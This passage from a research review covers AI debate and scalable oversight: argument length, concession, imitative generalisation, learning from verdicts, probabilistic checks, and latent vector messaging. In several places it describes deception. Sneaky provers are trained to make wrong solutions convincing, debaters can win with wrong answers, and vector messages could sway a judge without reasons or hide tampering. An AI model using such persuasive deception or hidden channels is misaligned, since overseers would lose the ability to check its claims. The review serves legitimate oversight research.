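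Khan and colleagues also varied the length of arguments, asking debaters for about 100, 200 or 300 words. Longer arguments won more often with a model judge, but they were not necessarily more truthful. In another trial, people judged debates with either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across the team's trials with GPT-4 models in which people only read the debates, so the extra length apparently made little difference. Still, more than half of the judges who answered a questionnaire said longer arguments were easier to judge.

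Kenton and colleagues found similar peak accuracy when they limited critics to 50, 100 or 150 words. They ran each limit only once in these comparisons, so they could have missed a small effect. They worry that short critiques can't explain subtle errors, but they base this on reading the debates, not on a measured loss of accuracy.

These tests cover a narrow range of lengths and questions. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates held in a single transcript, with no branches and no requirement to focus on one disputed point. It warns that this format could make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others impossible. A question about a short story is unlikely to reveal that problem, because a few well-chosen passages may be enough to answer it.

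Letting the judge comment or ask questions after each round adds a kind of move to the debate. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without it, and that model judges became less accurate. This is surprising, because a judge can use questions to direct the debate to whatever is still unclear. The experiment did not test whether debaters gain from questioning each other.

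**Numbered steps.** Kenton and colleagues required a solver to divide its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Peak accuracy was lower than with ordinary text, and the solver later became worse at mathematics while still persuading the judge. They suspect that the format distracted the model from solving the problem. They tested it without a critic, so nobody could use the numbers to point to a mistake.

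**Changing sides.** Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let models adopt the opponent's answer. They chose 620 difficult questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, the models identified the main point of disagreement, and each could change its answer after reading the other's argument. The average accuracies for two weak judges were:

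| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Discussion in which models could change sides | 62.1% |

The ability to concede seems valuable here, but the experiment also changed the models' instructions from trying to win to looking for the truth together. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, almost always accepted what they agreed on. The models were therefore doing most of the deciding instead of the judge.

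Always accepting the original answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the new method. In roughly a third of the discussions, the model that started with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, so the results don't show what would happen if one model tried to talk the other into a false answer. A more informative test for oversight would keep the two sides opposed and let them concede individual points without giving up the whole debate.

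## Knowledge that resists words and messages that are not words

In most of these experiments, the honest debater had reasons to give, even if some were hard to convey. The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates found an exception in a question about a slinky, a long, loose toy spring that can behave in surprising ways. Videos clearly show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers didn't expect debate to work when a debater has observations but no explanation.

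A debater could still win this argument if the rules allowed videos, since the judge would only have to watch one. Knowledge that comes from thousands of observations is harder to convey, because no single observation settles anything. Someone who has bred dogs for 30 years may recognise a breed at a glance and be unable to say how. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes a similar point about values, where people may have the right intuitions but be unable to state precise rules behind them.

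Even a rule that people can state works only if someone or something applies its words correctly. The same essay mentions commercial gender-recognition programs that misclassified about 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women.

In a debate, the dog breeder can only assert that a dog is a husky, and the opponent can just as easily deny it. Showing the judge every dog the breeder has learned from would take too long.

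### Turning experience into instructions

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains Paul Christiano's proposal for putting this kind of knowledge into a form people can use. Suppose people who don't know dog breeds have a set of dog photographs labelled by breed and want labels for a second set. Every husky in the first set is standing on snow, but some in the second set are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn to label a picture "husky" whenever its bottom half is white, and would then mislabel the huskies on grass.

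People would find that rule absurd, even though it fits every photograph in the first set. Imitative generalisation uses their sense of what is plausible to choose between rules:

1. A computer searches through possible instructions for labelling the photographs. Call a set of instructions $z$.
2. People judge how plausible some of these instructions are, and how likely a given label is if the instructions are correct. Models learn to predict both judgements, so that people don't have to look at every photograph.
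3. The search keeps the instructions with the highest score.
4. People use these instructions to label some photographs from the second set, and another model learns to imitate them.

If $D$ is the first set, and $x$ and $y$ are a photograph and its label, the score is

$$\log P(z) + \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well the instructions fit the labels. With some invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

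| Instructions for recognising a husky | Plausibility | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Any dog in a picture with a white lower half | −25 | −10 | −35 |
| A small dog with short legs | −4 | −200 | −204 |

People's judgement can separate the first two rules, though the labels alone can't. A debater could then defend a label by pointing to the instructions. Without the instructions, a dispute about a single photograph might lead back to the whole first set, where the evidence is.

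Barnes describes the method as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and sees the form of the instructions as a central difficulty. The instructions must be able to contain anything a neural network could learn, be easy for a computer to search, and make sense to people.

People can understand ordinary text, but writing down everything a vision model has learned would take an extremely long document. Debate might reduce this problem by helping people find the relevant parts. But it is unclear whether text of any reasonable length could convey some kinds of knowledge. Recognizing dogs is an easy case, because people are good at seeing and can use a diagram. Written instructions for predicting how a protein folds are much harder to imagine.

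The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People could then use some parts without understanding how they work. A blind person who had only text would have to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels. With the annotated network, they could learn that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat had all responded, and conclude that the dog was probably a husky.

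But the notes can be wrong. If the network has a part that detects snow and the notes call it a husky detector, the labels for the first set will still be right. A person might notice that this part doesn't depend on ears or fur and reject the notes as implausible. This check requires knowing roughly how a husky detector should work, and people have little such knowledge about proteins.

### Learning from verdicts alone

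Most debate theory assumes that the debaters can work out the right answer and the argument that will convince the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who still have to learn both. They argue that AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. For example, predicting protein structures looks like an extremely hard computational problem, and they think AlphaFold succeeds at it because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

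In the model, Alice and Bob face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, Alice predicts the answer, she and Bob exchange a fixed number of messages, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the right answer. They don't know exactly how the judge reaches verdicts, only that the judge belongs to some class $\mathcal{V}$ of possible judges.

Write $v(x, p_1, r_1, \dots, p_n, r_n)$ for the verdict on question $x$ when Alice's messages are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and Bob's replies are $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The right answer $h(x)$ is the only answer that Alice can secure whatever Bob says:

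$$\exists p_1\, \forall r_1 \cdots \exists p_n\, \forall r_n:\quad v(x, p_1, r_1, \dots, p_n, r_n) = h(x).$$

A mistake is a prediction that differs from $h(x)$. The main theorem covers deterministic debaters who cooperate to minimize mistakes. The smallest upper bound they can guarantee on their total number of mistakes equals a quantity called the *debate learning dimension* of $\mathcal{V}$.

To define this quantity, Lechner and colleagues imagine an adversary who chooses the questions and the verdicts. The adversary's only restriction is that some judge in $\mathcal{V}$ could have given all the verdicts so far. A tree lists the adversary's responses to everything the debaters might do, and each path $q$ through it is one possible history. The number of mistakes that a tree guarantees is

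$$\min_q \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_q} m(h, q),$$

where $\mathcal{H}_q$ contains the sets of right answers that are still possible after history $q$, and $m(h, q)$ is the number of mistakes the debaters have made if $h$ is correct. The dimension is the largest such number for any tree. It has to count past mistakes under every remaining possibility, because the debaters never find out which of their predictions were right.

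The dimension is 1 if all the questions have the same answer and the verdict always reveals it, because the debaters can be wrong at most once. If the questions never run out and their answers are unrelated facts, the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can make every new prediction wrong. Debaters who learn only from verdicts can therefore learn a pattern but not an endless list of unrelated facts.

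The theory also shows how debaters can keep winning without learning anything. One of its abstract constructions can be illustrated with a mushroom. Every debate is about whether the same mushroom is safe to eat, and the correct answer is always no. Alice can argue from the cap or from the gills. The judge understands gills and reaches the right verdict whenever Alice argues from them, but knows nothing about caps and adopts Bob's answer whenever she argues from the cap.

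| Alice's answer | Her argument | Verdict if Bob agrees with her | Verdict if Bob disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cap | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Gills | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Cap | Unsafe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Gills | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Alice picks a row at random, keeps it as long as she wins, and tries another when she loses. If Bob always disagrees, she loses an average of 1.5 debates before settling on the last row. If he always agrees, she has a one-in-four chance of starting with the first row, in which case she wins every debate with the wrong answer.

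If theorists rate Bob's strategies by how often he would lose in the worst case, all of them, including disagreeing, are equally good, because an Alice who argued correctly from the gills would always beat him. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which gives him a reason to disagree. A debater trained on actual wins would probably learn to disagree anyway, so the example is more useful for defining good play than for predicting how training would go.

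They also construct a case where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even under the better measure, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. They conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But the case is artificial, because on some of its questions Alice can only guess which argument will work, and the measure is so lenient about this that it also permits careless guessing on an easy question. Cooperation would also be risky for oversight, because the AI systems might not both aim to find the truth.

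The most worrying result is that a judge's errors can multiply in debate. When someone learns from labels and a few are wrong, the best methods eventually make only about one extra mistake for each wrong label. In debate, $k$ wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of $kd$ mistakes, where $d$ is the dimension. If $d = 10$, then 20 wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers. A judge who misreads one kind of argument could therefore cause many more mistakes than the number of debates they misread.

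These results don't solve the problem of knowledge without reasons, because the definition of a right answer requires Alice to have an argument that secures it. The theory covers facts the debaters have yet to learn, but not facts they know and can't argue for.

### Accepting a claim without following the reasons

A judge may not need an argument if the claim has consequences that are easy to test. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can accept a language model's claim because it has passed enough checks, even if the person can't follow how the model reached it. The paper's setting has only one model and no opposing debater.

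In the main example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser has a list of requirements that must all hold, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. One failure is enough to reject the schedule.

To decide how many passes are enough, the organiser needs a number $q$, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The organiser may also make errors, so let $c$ be the lowest probability of carrying out a check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

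$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. The organiser accepts the schedule when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that the organiser will tolerate. By the main theorem, the real risk never exceeds $\delta$, however cleverly the model answers. If the claim is false, the evidence doesn't grow on average, because the chance of dropping to zero cancels out the gain from a pass. So the chance that it ever reaches 20, for example, is at most 1 in 20.

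The table applies this rule to a list of 100 requirements with $\delta = 0.05$. The last column gives the guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule that has no conflicts, assuming the model always provides the right entries and the organiser has time for all the checks.

| Requirements that fail if there is a conflict | Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Correct schedule accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
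| At least 1 | 100% | 299 | 100% |
| At least 20 | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| At least 20 | 99% | 14 | 87% |
| At least 20 | 90% | 16 | 19% |

In the first row, the organiser would do better to go through the whole list, which takes only 100 checks. Random checks save work when a false claim is likely to fail each one, but a double booking may break only one requirement. In the last row, a careless organiser can keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule low, but may reject most of the good ones.

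Some mathematical claims are much better suited to this method. Suppose the claim is that two large tables of numbers multiply to give a third. A test by Rūsiņš Freivalds multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes far less work than multiplying the tables. A wrong product fails each test at least half the time, so the chance that it passes five independent tests is at most 1 in 32. The judge learns that the product is very probably right, but not how the model computed it.

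The organiser may also want to follow up anything that looks suspicious. The guarantee still holds if some checks remain random, but each passed check is then weaker evidence. If half are random, the probability that a false claim fails has to be halved in the calculation.

Each application needs its own values for $q$ and $c$, which are easier to find for some kinds of intuition than for others. The dog breeder can't explain how to recognise a husky, but can demonstrate the skill on random photographs of dogs with known pedigrees. No such test exists for an AI system's feeling that one particular bridge will collapse. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult science questions, with a second language model as the checker. Answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the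 simulations don't show how reliably a person would do the checks.

### Messages made of numbers

A richer language, such as the vectors that Pham and colleagues used, might help where words are inadequate. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary, and normally picks one token. In one example from Pham and colleagues, a model wrote "9" in a calculation where the right digit was "6". The model had given "6" some probability, but another model that read only "9" couldn't know that.

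In their system, called CIPHER, the model sends an average instead. Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45, it sends

$$0.55 \cdot \mathrm{emb}(9) + 0.45 \cdot \mathrm{emb}(6).$$

The other model receives a message that is weighted towards "9" but still contains some of the case for "6". In 2023, this method improved results on five reasoning tasks by 0.5% to 5.0% compared with debates in words, though no judge had to choose between the debaters.

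Later systems send more of what happens inside the model. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 of them, most from 2025 and 2026. Some send hidden states, the lists of numbers a model passes from one layer to the next. A hidden state reflects the surrounding text as well as the current token. Others send the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read so that it can refer back to them. The receiving model can then continue almost as if it had read the same text.

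*KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting such caches from tampering, reports that earlier studies found consistent gains from sending caches instead of text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. A full cache is large, so the system described in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends only the part from one useful layer.

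Liu estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of hidden states, because a debater can send many tokens, and about 2,700 of them would match the capacity of one hidden state. Much of what a hidden state contains may also be irrelevant to the receiver, and Liu warns that a larger message can make the result worse if the two models' internal representations don't match.

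A human judge can't use any of this directly, because the numbers have meaning only through their effect on a model that can process them. People can translate a CIPHER message by replacing each vector with the nearest token. In the example, this would probably give "9" and lose the information about "6" that made the vector useful. A hidden state or a cache usually can't be translated this simply.

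A judge model could read the vectors if it had the same architecture as the debaters or a trained adapter. But a vector isn't a claim that the opponent can quote, deny or hold the sender to later. It also enters the judge's calculations directly, so a dishonest debater might be able to change the verdict without giving a reason. Vectors can carry more information than English, but they are probably much worse for refutation and commitment, which debate depends on.

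Liu recommends ordinary language wherever people need to review what was said, and suggests that some systems send both a short readable message for people and a vector for the details. Somebody then has to check that the two agree. Liu cites evidence that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache. Debaters could use vectors more safely to prepare their arguments if the judge relies only on the text.

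Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when debaters use words, they can convey more than is needed for the verdict if the language lets them choose among correct statements.

### Training models to write for a weaker reader

Another way to help the judge is to keep ordinary language and train models to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger one, the prover, to write solutions. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when they told it to be helpful, and of incorrect solutions when they told it to be sneaky. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

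Although the training used only a small model as the reader, people working under time pressure also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the same training also produces more convincing errors. A developer would have to keep the sneaky version away from users.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for right answers, it solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. They use the term *legibility tax* for the accuracy a model loses in becoming easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy in that study was 60% with the training for clarity and 80% without it.

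Kim and Lee tried to avoid this cost by splitting the job in two. One model, the solver, learns only to find right answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for the verifier and has to keep the solver's answer. They tested this on similar problems with a small model from 2023:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
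| One model trained to be both right and easy to check | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also saw its solutions become shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. The single model may have done so badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing.

Both methods need problems with known answers. The translator, for example, earns reward for being convincing when the solver is right and loses it for being convincing when the solver is wrong. Nobody could give this reward directly on questions that people can't answer, so developers would have to hope that clear writing carries over from easier questions. The translator also has to find an argument that the reader can check, and there may not be one for some of what the solver has learned.
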